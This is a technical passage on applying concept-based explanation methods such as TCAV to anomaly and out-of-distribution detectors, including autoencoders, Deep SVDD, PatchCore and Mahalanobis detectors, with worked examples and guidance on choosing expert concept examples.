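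Some designers deliberately use an encoder that does not find the closest point on the curved surface. *Greedy construction of quadratic manifolds for nonlinear dimensionality reduction* (2024) combines a linear encoder with a nonlinear decoder because the linear encoder requires less computation. The residual is then perpendicular to the directions the encoder uses, but generally not to the surface.

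A nonzero gradient at the bottleneck can reflect an encoding error rather than an effect of the concept. Suppose normal parts lie on the curve (*t*, *t*²), the encoder is *z* = *x₁*, and the decoder returns (*z*, *z*²). The autoencoder reconstructs every normal part perfectly. It reconstructs the anomaly (1, 2) as (1, 1), with a residual of (0, 1) and a score of 1. At this point *J* is (1, 2), so the gradient is −2 × (1 × 0 + 2 × 1) = −4. If the code entry stands for "large", the test result is that "large" lowers the anomaly score. But the gradient is nonzero because the encoder's code for this part, 1, is not the best one. The best code is about 1.37, which would lower the score to 0.15, and the gradient there is zero.

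Training only on normal data can't correct such an error, because the error occurs only away from the curve. The encoder *z* = *x₁* + (*x₂* − *x₁*²) gives the same codes as the original on every normal part. For the anomaly (1, 2), however, its code is 2, the reconstruction is (2, 4), and the gradient is +18, so the two autoencoders give opposite answers about "large". This is a serious problem for tests counted over flagged inputs or missed anomalies, because nothing in the training data determines what the encoder does on them.

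Many autoencoders compute each code entry as a weighted sum plus an adjustable constant. Changing that constant shifts the code of every input by the same amount. Once training has converged, a tiny change to the constant no longer changes the average error, so the average gradient of the error with respect to the code must be zero over the normal training inputs. The average derivative is therefore zero for every concept, whether or not the detector responds to it.

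The TCAV score can still be far from neutral when the average derivative is zero. If the derivative is 0.1 for 90 inputs and −0.9 for the other 10, the average is zero but the TCAV score is 0.9, which reflects an uneven spread of encoding errors. The average won't be exactly zero for new inputs or when training stops early, but it is a useful check. If it is close to zero for every concept, including meaningless ones, the analyst has learned little about the concepts.

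### When the autoencoder rebuilds anomalies

In the cases so far, the test failed even though the detector worked. But an autoencoder can also reconstruct an anomaly well, and then the anomaly score really doesn't respond to the concept.

Bouman and Heskes prove that PCA and linear autoencoders reconstruct some inputs perfectly at any distance from the training data. In the example above, the surface that the network learned extends without limit, so a part with a width of 1,000 has a score of 0 even if no normal part is wider than 2.

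Nonlinear networks can behave similarly. Many use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Far enough from the training data, no more units switch on or off, so the network acts like a linear one and extends its surface in a straight line. Bouman and Heskes trained small networks on two-dimensional data, using either clusters of 100 points each or 100 points along a noisy curve, and mapped the reconstruction error over the surrounding area. The ReLU networks reconstructed some regions well outside the data almost perfectly. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, stayed closer to the data but reconstructed some points between two clusters too well.

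They then trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To look for failures, they decoded points from across the code space and ran each resulting image through the autoencoder. One image that looked like none of the three digits had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for a normal digit was 8.47. Similarly, in a network trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while normal digits had errors of at least 1.61.

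These results show that anomalous images the network rebuilds well exist, but not how often real anomalies go undetected, because Bouman and Heskes searched for such images and generated them with the network's own decoder. Whether they found regions of such images also depended on the choice of digits and the random initialization. In some runs, a region disappeared after one pass through the data and came back after the next. A concept result may therefore not hold even for another network trained with the same architecture.

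Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, 2026) repeated the experiment on 4, 5 and 7 with real digits as the anomalies. The same type of network reached an AUROC of 0.866, so most of the other digits scored higher than the normal ones. The digit 1 was an exception because the autoencoder reconstructed it with little error.

To find out why, they used a version with a larger code and trained a second autoencoder to rebuild the first one's codes. The digit 1 had a small error in the image and a large one in the code, and the reverse was true for the digit 8. They conclude that the first autoencoder removes what is unusual about an 8 before it reaches the code, whereas what is unusual about a 1 survives in the code but hardly affects the image error.

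This resembles the two-dimensional example, but with real images. A concept classifier fitted to the codes would probably detect the features that distinguish a 1 more reliably than those that distinguish an 8, even though the anomaly score depends more on the features of the 8. Yamaç and colleagues didn't run concept tests, and the comparison comes from one set of digits, so this prediction needs testing.

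High accuracy for a concept classifier may mean something different in an autoencoder than in a supervised classifier. In a zebra classifier, high accuracy for "striped" is a precondition for the network using stripes. An autoencoder trained only on normal data detects scratches by failing to reconstruct them, which it does most reliably when the bottleneck code contains no information about them. High accuracy for "scratched" at the bottleneck is therefore a reason to check whether the decoder reconstructs scratches. It doesn't prove that the decoder does, since a scratch can change the code without appearing in the reconstruction.

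### Editing the concept in the input

The simplest fix is to change the concept in the input, rerun the whole detector and compare the scores, which doesn't require a CAV. Editing the input changes both the activations and the reconstruction target, so the comparison captures the full effect. In the two-dimensional example, changing (1, 0) to (1, 2) raises the score from 0 to 4.

Even the correct input derivative can be zero where a larger edit would raise the score. At the intact part (1, 0), the derivative along (0, 1) is 2 × 0 = 0, because a perfectly rebuilt input has the lowest possible score and the slope at a minimum is zero in every direction. An analyst who wants to know whether scratches would make a normal part look unusual therefore needs to add a scratch of realistic depth. The effect also depends on the starting point. Adding a depth of 2 raises the score from 0 to 4 for the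 intact part, but from 4 to 16 for the part (1, 2), which already has a scratch.

Yamaç and colleagues provide a real example with blur, although they don't describe it as a concept test. They trained several autoencoders on sharp photographs and compared how well each one rebuilt sharp and motion-blurred images, using a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels that rises as the error falls. Blurred images have less fine detail to reconstruct, so strong blur raised a variational autoencoder's ratio from 27.59 to 37.01 decibels, making the error almost nine times smaller.

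Over seven blur settings, this model had an average AUROC of 0.133, so it usually gave the sharp image the higher anomaly score. For a plain autoencoder, the ratio went from 63.04 to 62.72, because it reconstructed sharp and blurred images almost equally well. A user who expects blur to raise the anomaly score would learn from this edit that it usually lowers the first model's score and barely changes the second's.

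Editing is easy in tables of sensor readings but can be hard in photographs. A painted scratch also adds artificial edges and the wrong image noise, which the autoencoder may reconstruct badly. A control edit helps separate their effect on the score from that of the scratch itself. For example, the analyst can paste a patch of the same size from another intact part into the same place, then subtract the resulting change in score from the change the painted scratch caused.

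### Looking for the concept in the residual

If the code has lost the concept, the residual may still contain it. An analyst can run the concept set and the comparison set through the autoencoder and fit the linear classifier to the residuals. In the example, the scratched parts all have the residual (0, 2) and the intact parts all have (0, 0), so the classifier can separate them and the CAV is (0, 1). The anomaly score is the squared length of the residual *r*, so its derivative along the CAV *v* is 2*r* · *v*. At the input (1, 2) this is 4, the correct value. De Santis and colleagues take a related approach by splitting PatchCore's residuals into features.

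The TCAV score has a different meaning here because the sign of 2*r* · *v* depends only on whether the residual points towards the concept. A score of 0.9 over flagged parts means that 90% of them have a residual that points at least partly towards the concept. This is useful, but it describes the parts more than it describes the detector.

Engineers who monitor industrial equipment have long used the residual to diagnose faults in this way. They fit PCA to normal sensor readings, take the squared residual as the alarm signal and ask which sensor caused it. Write *P* for the matrix that replaces a reading by its closest point on the normal surface, so that (*I* − *P*)*x* is the residual (with the average reading subtracted first). *ABIGX* (2023) gives the squared part of the residual that lies along a candidate fault direction *u* as

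$$\left( u^\top (I-P)\, x \right)^2$$

A related method, which *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) applies to aircraft, looks for the amount of a fault that one would have to subtract from the reading to make the alarm signal as small as possible. The resulting drop in the score is

$$\frac{\left( u^\top (I-P)\, x \right)^2}{u^\top (I-P)\, u}$$

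In these methods *u* usually stands for a single sensor, but the algebra also works when *u* is a concept direction in the input. For the part (1, 2) and the direction "scratched", the best amount to subtract is 2 and the score drops by 4, so the scratch accounts for the whole score. For "wide", the denominator is zero because the autoencoder can rebuild any width.

Residuals can also point to the wrong cause. Suppose two sensors normally agree, and a fault raises one of them by 2, giving the reading (2, 0). The closest normal reading is (1, 1), and the residual is (1, −1), so both sensors look equally faulty, an effect engineers call smearing. When only one sensor is faulty, the plain squared residual can even be larger for a healthy sensor than for the faulty one. The measure with the denominator never ranks a healthy sensor above the faulty one, but in this two-sensor case it gives both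 sensors the same score.

Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders*, tried to trace the reconstruction error back to its cause. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from a network's output and distributes its value backwards, layer by layer, according to how much each unit contributed. As with TCAV, the difficulty is that the error depends on both the input and the reconstruction, and they also treat the input as a constant. They start with each of the *m* reconstructed features' share of the error, $(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2/m$, rather than with the gradient of the error. Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstructed value, and the shares add up to the full reconstruction error.

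The method was tested on a detector for suspicious database commands, trained on about 10 million unlabelled records with 21 features. Each test changed one feature of a clean record so that the anomaly score rose, then checked whether an explanation ranked that feature near the top. In the hardest version, the autoencoder reconstructed the changed feature well but made larger errors on the other features. Each version used 100 altered records. Plain residuals did well on the simple changes and poorly on the hard ones. Relevance propagation did well on all of them. SHAP, which rescores many altered copies of the input, did too, but it took thousands of times longer.

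The results on photographs were less convincing. On ten types of damage from MVTec AD, the average precision for locating the damaged pixels was 0.328 with relevance propagation and 0.298 with plain residuals (1 would be perfect). Relevance propagation was better on five types and worse on the other five, including all three kinds of damage to hazelnuts. It scored 0.888 against 0.494 on misplaced transistors, and without that type, plain residuals would have had a slightly higher average.

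The bottleneck also limits relevance propagation. In the two-dimensional example, the whole error is in the reconstructed scratch depth. That output is always 0 because it has no connection to the code, so the basic rule would have to divide zero by zero to pass the error back.

### Reconstructing frozen features

A third repair is to use a detector in which the target moves together with the activation. Such a detector first runs the image through a pretrained network whose weights stay frozen, and then reconstructs the resulting features instead of the pixels. If *a* is the list of features and *R*(*a*) its reconstruction, the score is

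$$s(a) = \lVert a - R(a) \rVert^2$$

The score is now a function of the activation *a* alone, which is the condition that TCAV needs. A step towards "scratched" changes both the features and their reconstruction, and the score registers the difference. If PCA does the reconstructing, and *a* has the average normal feature list subtracted, the gradient is

$$\nabla_a s = 2(I-P)\,a$$

If the features are the two measurements from the earlier example, *P* keeps the width and drops the scratch depth, so the gradient at *a* = (1, 2) is (0, 4). The derivative along (0, 1) is 4, the same as for the input. The test also works at earlier layers of the frozen network, because the target and the reconstruction both depend on them.

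*FRE* (2022) used PCA in this way on the intermediate features of pretrained networks, and found that layers near the middle located anomalies best. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) applied it to DINOv2, a large pretrained image network. It averages the features of each image patch over seven layers, fits PCA to the patches of a few normal images and keeps enough directions to cover 99% of the variation. Each patch's score is its squared residual, and the image's score is the mean of the highest 1% of patch scores. With a single normal image per product, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.971 on MVTec AD and 0.932 on VisA, another collection of product photographs. An analyst can therefore get a usable gradient without accepting a weak detector.

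SubspaceAD (Lendering et al.) adds 30 randomly rotated copies of each normal image before fitting PCA, so rotation becomes part of normal variation. A test for "rotated" should then give derivatives close to zero for most products. SubspaceAD leaves out the rotations for transistors, whose orientation matters, so the same test should give clearly positive derivatives for rotated transistors. Both predictions would be easy to check, and if the transistor derivatives weren't clearly positive, the concept direction would be suspect.

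For a normal patch, the sign of the derivative can still depend on noise, because the residual consists mostly of the minor variation that PCA left out. Only the highest-scoring 1% of patches count towards the image score, so a step applied to the rest has no effect, and a CAV fitted to whole images may not describe the patches that determine the score. To fit a CAV to those patches, experts would have to mark where the scratch is, or the analyst would have to select the patches in some other way.

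As with PatchCore, the ability to distinguish scratches may come from the pretrained network, so finding the concept is little evidence of what the detector learned from normal parts. A step along a CAV can also produce features that no real photograph would. The analyst can check for this by scratching a few parts, photographing them again and comparing the actual rise in the score with the rise the derivative predicts.

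## How do concept tests behave on one-class, nearest-neighbour and out-of-distribution detectors?

Unlike an autoencoder's reconstruction error, the scores of Deep SVDD and PatchCore depend only on the features, because the centre and the stored patches are fixed. The directional derivative therefore describes these scores correctly, except at points where a different stored patch becomes the nearest. Problems arise when TCAV counts the signs of these derivatives. The examples below use invented numbers.

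### Distance to a centre

Write *a* for the features φ(*x*) that Deep SVDD computes for an input. The anomaly score is $s = \lVert a - c \rVert^2$, and its derivative along a concept direction *v* is

$$S(x) = 2\,(a - c) \cdot v$$

The dot product $(a - c) \cdot v$ is the input's position along the concept direction, measured from the centre. As in the earlier gloss example, the sign of the derivative shows only which side of the centre the input is on.

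Suppose half the normal inputs lie at −1 along *v* and half at +1. The derivatives of the anomaly score along *v* are −2 and +2, so the TCAV score for normal inputs is 0.5, and the concept would fail the usual significance test. But a flagged input at +3 has a derivative of 6, and its position along *v* adds 9 to its anomaly score. If all the flagged inputs lie there, their TCAV score is 1.

A misplaced centre can produce the opposite error. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* criticises the common practice of estimating the centre from an initialised network instead of learning it. If the normal inputs lie between +0.1 and +0.3 from the centre along *v*, every derivative is positive and the TCAV score is 1, although the concept direction adds at most 0.09 to any of their scores.

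Squaring the position solves both problems. The result, $((a - c) \cdot v)^2 = S(x)^2/4$, is the part of the squared distance that lies along the concept direction. In the first example it is 1 for the normal inputs and 9 for the flagged ones, which shows that the flagged inputs are unusual in this respect. Squaring removes the sign, so the analyst should report separately whether the inputs have too much or too little of the concept.

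The squared position describes where an input lies, but not what would happen if someone scratched the part. The second derivative, which measures how the slope itself changes, seems suited to that. At the feature layer, however, it equals 2 for every concept, because the score curves equally in all directions and every CAV has length 1. What differs between concepts is how far a real change moves the features. If a scratch changes them by *d*, the anomaly score changes by

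$$s(a + d) - s(a) = 2\,(a - c) \cdot d + \lVert d \rVert^2$$

For a part at the centre, only the last term remains, so a scratch that moves its features by 3 raises the score by 9, while a speck of dust that moves them by 0.2 raises it by 0.04. TCAV discards this difference when it scales both directions to length 1. An analyst can measure *d* from the same before-and-after photographs used to check the effect predicted from a derivative. It is easier to estimate *d* as the difference between the average features of scratched and intact parts, but this estimate also includes any other difference between the two groups.

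At an earlier layer, the second derivative is more useful. Let *J* be the matrix of rates at which the features change with that layer's activations. If the network between the two layers consists of ReLU units and weighted sums, the second derivative along *v* is $2\lVert Jv \rVert^2$ wherever it exists. It is large if a small step towards the concept moves the features far in any direction, and zero if the step doesn't change them. It is never negative, so the analyst can average it over normal inputs without values cancelling. It would also reveal a network that maps nearly every input to the centre, because $Jv$ would be close to zero for every concept.

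### Distance to the nearest stored patch

PatchCore's basic score is the largest distance between a patch and its nearest stored neighbour. Let *r* be the residual for that patch, its features minus those of the neighbour. The derivative along a concept direction is

$$S(x) = \frac{r \cdot v}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

This derivative is the cosine of the angle between the residual and the concept direction, so it always lies between −1 and 1. For example, a residual of (3, 4) has length 5. If "scratched" is the direction (1, 0) and "stained" is (0, 1), the derivatives along them are 3/5 = 0.6 and 4/5 = 0.8. PatchCore uses only the largest patch distance, so the derivative is zero for every other patch.

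The gradient of a distance doesn't grow with the distance, so it doesn't reflect how unusual an input is. Residuals of (3, 4) and (30, 40) both give derivatives of 0.6 and 0.8, although the second patch is ten times as far from anything normal. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018) make this objection to gradient explanations of outliers in general in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*. Multiplying each derivative by the length of the residual corrects the problem, giving 3 and 4 for the first patch and 30 and 40 for the second.

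The shares of the squared distance that lie along "scratched" and "stained" are 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 1. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon use squared shares like these to divide an outlier score among pixels. Their detector is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), an older method that compares an input with selected training examples, and they rewrite its score as a softened minimum over distances. The same arithmetic works for concepts as long as the concept directions are at right angles to each other.

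### Overlapping concepts

Concept directions usually aren't at right angles. *Explaining Explainability (2024)* shows that the CAVs for different concepts can be entangled. For instance, if many of the scratched examples are also rough, the "scratched" and "rough" directions will point partly the same way.

Suppose "scratched" is (1, 0), "rough" is (0.6, 0.8), and a patch has the residual (5, 0). The derivatives are 1 for "scratched" and 0.6 for "rough". Their squares are 1 and 0.36, so the two concepts seem to account for 136% of the squared distance. The whole residual lies along "scratched", and "rough" seems to account for 36% only because its direction overlaps with that of "scratched".

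To avoid counting the overlap twice, the analyst can fit all the concepts at once, by looking for the amounts $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ that best reproduce the residual:

$$r \approx \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2$$

For the residual (5, 0), the fit gives 5 for "scratched" and 0 for "rough". For (3, 4), it gives 0 and 5, because that residual points exactly in the "rough" direction.

The joint fit becomes unstable when two directions are almost parallel. If the second direction is (0.995, 0.1), a residual of (5, 0) goes entirely to the first concept. But a residual of (5, 0.5) gives 0.025 for the first concept and 5 for the second, so a small change in the residual moves nearly all the credit to the second concept. The analyst can still report how much of the squared residual the two concepts explain together, which never exceeds 100%, but the data don't support dividing that share between them.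 Squared positions in Deep SVDD need the same treatment.

### When the nearest neighbour changes

Suppose two stored patches lie at 0 and 10 along the concept direction. A patch at 4.9 is nearest to the one at 0, so its residual is +4.9 and the derivative is +1. A patch at 5.1 is nearest to the one at 10, so its residual is −4.9 and the derivative is −1. The patches are nearly identical and have the same anomaly score, but TCAV counts the first as positive and the second as negative. The derivative doesn't exist at exactly 5.

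The derivative can also mislead for a patch well away from the switch. At 4, the score is 4 and the derivative is +1, which predicts a score of 7 after a step of 3. But the step moves the patch to 7, only 3 from the other stored patch, so the score falls to 3. An analyst who takes a step of realistic size therefore has to search for the nearest neighbour again.

A softened minimum removes the jump by including every stored patch and giving nearer ones more weight. If the weights fall off exponentially with distance, the derivative is about +0.1 at 4.9 and −0.1 at 5.1. But it is zero halfway between the stored patches, where their effects cancel, even though this is the most unusual position between them. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon describe both the jumps and the vanishing gradient. Their method assigns part of the outlier score to each stored example, then divides that part according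 to squared shares. Contributions from opposite sides therefore add up instead of cancelling, so the concept in this example would receive the full score at the midpoint.

### Detectors attached to a classifier

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs that differ from a classifier's training data, so that they can be left unlabelled. For example, it could flag a photograph of a kitchen given to a zebra classifier. Many of these detectors compute their score from the classifier's activations or logits, so they depend on class labels, which the detectors above lack.

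The energy detector, for example, flags inputs whose logits are low overall. With $h_k$ for the logit of class *k*, its anomaly score is $s = -\log \sum_k \exp(h_k)$, and the derivative along a concept is

$$S(x) = -\sum_k p_k\, S_k(x)$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class *k* and $S_k$ is the ordinary TCAV derivative for that class. If the classifier gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 and "horse" 0.1, and a step towards "striped" changes their logits at rates of 2 and −1, the derivative is −(1.8 − 0.1) = −1.7. Stripes make this input look more normal.

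Adding 3 to every logit lowers the energy detector's anomaly score by 3 without changing any class probability. Concepts that explain the classifier's choice of class can therefore miss something the detector depends on.

The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the training features, but divides by how much those features normally vary. With mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the score and its derivative are

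$$s = (a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu), \qquad S(x) = 2\,(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

The Mahalanobis detector scores an input by its squared distance from the mean, scaled by the variance in each direction. In practice, it often uses one mean per class and takes the nearest. Suppose the features have a variance of 4 along a colour direction and 0.25 along an uncorrelated texture direction. A shift of 2 from the mean raises the score by 1 if it is in colour and by 16 if it is in texture. A concept that varies widely among normal inputs therefore has to change a lot to raise the score noticeably.

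Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon show a similar effect in an experiment with two-part pictures. Normal pictures had a particular digit on the left and a blank area on the right, and some outliers had a wrong digit in both places. Their method for the one-class SVM marked both halves. A model that divides each pixel's squared deviation by its normal variance gave little weight to the wrong digit on the left, where normal pictures already vary. They call this explanation incorrect, and it does miss half of what is odd about the picture, but it accurately describes what determines that model's score.

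Dividing by the normal variance may cause real detectors to miss black ink on photographs of skin. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors, most of them attached to image classifiers, on images with ink marks, colour charts and other foreign objects. On a classifier that sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Unfamiliar colours lowered the AUROC by an average of 7.1 percentage points across all the detectors that use hidden-layer features, and by 1.5 points across those that use the classifier's output or its last features.

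Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts without changing their texture, to rule out other differences between the images. Most detectors still did better on charts in lesion-like colours. This experiment intervenes on a concept in the input, so it is stronger evidence than a directional derivative.

They also found that the concepts a detector responds to depend partly on what its classifier learned. One classifier learned to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright on chest X-rays, and its Mahalanobis detector was better at finding bright squares than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the classifier, the detector became better at finding dark squares.

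In the skin classifier, the feature directions most sensitive to ink colour tended to have high variance, with a correlation of 0.47. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap between ink colours for several detectors, even though Anthony and colleagues had chosen those directions using colour charts. This supports the variance explanation, but the correlation is low enough that other causes could also contribute. Variance can't be the only cause, since Deep SVDD doesn't divide by it and showed a similar drop. On metal nuts, the AUROC of nearest-neighbour detection fell from 0.710 to 0.369 when the ink colour was unlike the nut, but the test had only 16 images with ink.

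"Ink" is therefore too broad for a concept test. A concept set of red marks could give a strong result that doesn't hold for black marks.

### A large derivative can mean that the concept is missing

Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, use a concept derivative as the detector itself. They split a medical classifier's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. For each class, they add up the directions of the 20 most active features. For a new image, they take a step along the predicted class's direction and measure how much that class's logit rises. For a small step, the rise is the TCAV derivative multiplied by the step length.

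Images count as anomalous when a step along the class direction causes a large rise in the logit, because a large rise can mean that the concept is missing. This happens because the network's last stage rescales each activation to a standard size. As a simplified example, suppose the network scales a two-number activation to length 1 and uses the first number as the logit. An activation of (3, 0) already points entirely in the class direction, so a step along (1, 0) has no effect after scaling. At (0, 3), where the class direction is absent, the derivative is 1/3. An analyst should therefore report the amount of the concept in the activation along with the derivative.

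The detector reached an AUROC of 0.937 on retinal scans and 0.953 on tissue slides, the best results among 13 methods. On endoscopy images it reached 0.796, below the Mahalanobis detector's 0.841. Chhetri and colleagues attribute this to poorer concept directions, caused by a small training set of 800 images per class. A clinical expert working blind found that images that activated the same concept shared medical features, and also picked out OOD images that lacked those features. This is encouraging, but it is a qualitative check by one person.

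The result of a concept test also depends on the layer tested. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built from sparse features at several layers of an image classifier. Earlier layers were better at separating textures and corrupted images from normal ones, while the last layer was best for some unfamiliar objects. A concept test on an early layer may therefore find the concept "blurred" easily, even if a detector that uses only the last layer hardly responds to blur.

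### Rebuilding a detector from its concepts

Instead of testing one concept at a time, an analyst can check whether a set of concepts is sufficient to reproduce the detector. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, do this in four steps:

1. They take the activation φ(*x*) at a late layer of the classifier, which has one list of numbers for each patch of the image.
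2. They compute the dot product of each list with *m* concept vectors of length 1, the columns of a matrix *C*. This replaces each list with *m* concept scores.
3. A small network *g* rebuilds the original activation from the concept scores alone.
4. They pass the rebuilt activation through the rest of the classifier and run the detector again.

If the rebuilt detector works as well as the original, the concept scores contain the information that its performance requires. **Detection completeness** measures this by comparing the AUROC of the two detectors, after subtracting the 0.5 that guessing would give:

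$$\eta = \frac{\max_g \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{rebuilt}) - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}(\text{original}) - 0.5}$$

If the original AUROC is 0.9 and the rebuilt one is 0.8, the completeness is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. (The detector scores are higher for normal inputs, but reversing their sign leaves these AUROCs unchanged.) Classification completeness is the same ratio for the classifier, with accuracy in place of AUROC and random-guess accuracy in place of 0.5.

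Two detectors can have the same AUROC but make different mistakes, so Choi and colleagues also train the concepts to keep each image's detector score close to its original value.

**Concept separability** measures how clearly the concept scores distinguish flagged images from those that the detector passes. For each image and concept, they keep the largest absolute score over all patches. They then compute

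$$J_{\mathrm{sep}} = (\mu_{\mathrm{out}} - \mu_{\mathrm{in}})^\top S_w^{-1} (\mu_{\mathrm{out}} - \mu_{\mathrm{in}})$$

where $\mu_{\mathrm{out}}$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{in}}$ are the average concept scores of flagged and passed images, and $S_w$ is the scatter within the two groups. With a single concept, suppose two passed images score 1 and 3 and two flagged images score 6 and 8. The averages are 5 apart, each image is 1 from its group's average, and the separability is 25/4 = 6.25. If the flagged images score 3 and 5 instead, it is 4/4 = 1.

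Choi and colleagues tested five detectors on a classifier that identifies 50 kinds of animals with 92% accuracy, using 100 concept vectors. The detectors were energy, Mahalanobis, one that uses the highest class probability, and two refinements of it, ODIN and Generalized ODIN. The anomalies were photographs from two scene collections, Places and SUN, and one texture collection. The concepts in the comparison came from an earlier method that learns them for the classifier alone.

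| Detector | Places: classifier-only concepts | Places: concepts for both | Textures: classifier-only concepts | Textures: concepts for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.774 | 0.960 | 0.593 | 0.937 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.973 | 0.618 | 0.945 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.971 | 0.605 | 0.951 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 | 0.557 | 0.936 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 | 0.591 | 0.949 |

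The values are detection completeness. The results for SUN were close to those for Places. The classifier-only concepts had a classification completeness of 0.977 to 0.990, so they reproduced the classifier almost perfectly but not its detectors. For a detector with an original AUROC of 0.95, a completeness of 0.557 would mean an AUROC of 0.75 when rebuilt from the concepts. Training the concepts for both classification and detection closed most of the gap without making the classifier worse.

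This is good evidence that explaining a classifier doesn't automatically explain its detector, but the gap may not always be due to missing concepts. Choi and colleagues learn the concepts and the rebuilding network *g* together, and a *g* trained only for the classifier may distort features that the detector needs. Retraining *g* for the detector, with the classifier's concepts held fixed, would show how much of the gap comes from the concepts themselves.

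The separability results are harder to interpret. The paper reports each one as a relative improvement over the classifier-only concepts, so those concepts should score 0. But for the detector that uses the highest class probability, it lists 0.694 for them and 2.756 for the new ones, so it is safer to rely only on the order of the values. High separability isn't independent evidence either, because the concepts are trained to separate the flagged images from the rest. Increasing separability too much also lowered detection completeness and made the example patches for each concept less alike, so the concepts were harder to name.

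Choi and colleagues rank the concepts by Shapley value, which is the average gain in detection completeness from adding a concept to every possible subset of the others. Two concepts that carry the same information split the credit, which avoids the double counting described above. For images that the classifier labelled "collie", the energy detector's top concepts were ones the researchers described as "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". The detector missed one scene from Places because it scored as high on furry skin as a normal collie picture, and the photograph did show such fur. The detector also flagged a photograph of a horse that the classifier had mistaken for a collie, and the concept scores suggested adding more varied horses to the training data.

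### Using the method with expert concepts

An inspector can't query this method about scratches, because it learns its own 100 concept vectors and people name them afterwards by looking at example patches. There may be no vector for "scratched". Choi and colleagues ran no user study, so we don't know whether the explanations help people judge a detector.

The method needs a classifier trained on labelled images and a separate set of outliers. In the main experiments, the outliers were 30,000 everyday photographs without any of the 50 animals. When Choi and colleagues replaced them with distorted versions of the training images, the energy detector's completeness barely changed (0.940 on Places and 0.927 on textures). Artificial outliers may therefore be enough, but this may not hold for subtle defects, because a scratched part differs from an intact one far less than kitchens and textures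 differ from animal photographs.

However, the rebuilding step doesn't require learned concepts, so an analyst could fill *C* with CAVs from expert-labelled examples and train only *g*. If the completeness were 0.3, most of the detector's performance would depend on something the experts hadn't named. A high value would be harder to interpret, since a flexible *g* might rebuild the activation from almost any large set of directions. Repeating the calculation with the same number of random vectors would provide a baseline.

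For Deep SVDD or PatchCore, the analyst could rebuild the features from the concepts and recompute the distances without a classifier. The analyst could then compare each image's original and rebuilt anomaly scores without labelled anomalies. But normal images alone would only show whether the concepts explain ordinary variation. The analyst would still need images of some defective parts to find out whether the concepts explain the alarms.

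## How should experts choose and label the concept examples?

A CAV reflects whatever difference the linear classifier finds between two sets of examples, and that difference may not be scratches even if one set is labeled "scratched". An expert who wants to test a detector for scratches therefore needs to choose both sets so that scratches are the main difference between them.

### What an expert supplies

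A written definition should settle borderline cases, such as whether a machining groove counts as a scratch, so that a second person would sort the pictures the same way. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) wrote their definitions as rules when testing a network that predicts kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. For the concept of treatment with NSAIDs, painkillers that can damage the kidneys, the positive examples were admissions in which the patient had normal kidney function, then received an NSAID and then developed a kidney injury.

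According to Schwalbe, labels can be yes-or-no values, masks that mark the relevant pixels, categories or continuous values. Masks take more work to make, but they help with patch-based detectors such as PatchCore.

The expert also supplies comparison examples, which lack the concept but should match the positive examples in everything else.

Finally, the expert should write down the expected result before anyone runs the test. In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues took their expected results from a seven-point checklist that dermatologists use to tell melanoma from harmless moles. For instance, an irregular streak at the edge of a mole suggests melanoma, while a regular one suggests a benign mole. Because they knew which diagnosis each sign suggested, they could convert the TCAV scores so that 1 always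 meant the expected result.

For an anomaly detector, experts should state how much they expect a concept to change the anomaly score. For example, they might expect glare of a given strength to change an intact part's score by less than a tenth of its distance to the threshold. "Glare doesn't matter" would be too vague to test. A TCAV score near 0.5 can't replace this test, because a distance-based detector can produce that score for a concept it depends on.

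### Three kinds of concept

An audit needs concepts that should raise the anomaly score and concepts that shouldn't. It helps to divide the second group into harmless variation and artefacts.

| Kind | Examples | Expected effect on the anomaly score | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Crack, tumour | Clear rise | The detector will miss such defects |
| Harmless variation | Lighting, healthy variant | Too small to cause an alarm | The normal training data are too narrow |
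| Artefact | Scanner mark, ruler in the picture | None in either direction | The detector may use a shortcut |

Harmless variation belongs to normal objects and conditions, so the usual remedy is to add more varied normal examples. An artefact comes from how people record the data, and it can correlate with the diagnosis. If doctors mostly place a ruler beside moles that worry them, a detector that reacts to rulers will look accurate in testing. Artefacts can also hide disease, and a scanner mark that lowers the anomaly score of a diseased scan is at least as dangerous as one that raises the score of a healthy scan. The expert should therefore collect examples with and without the defect, and include cases with and without the artefact in each group.

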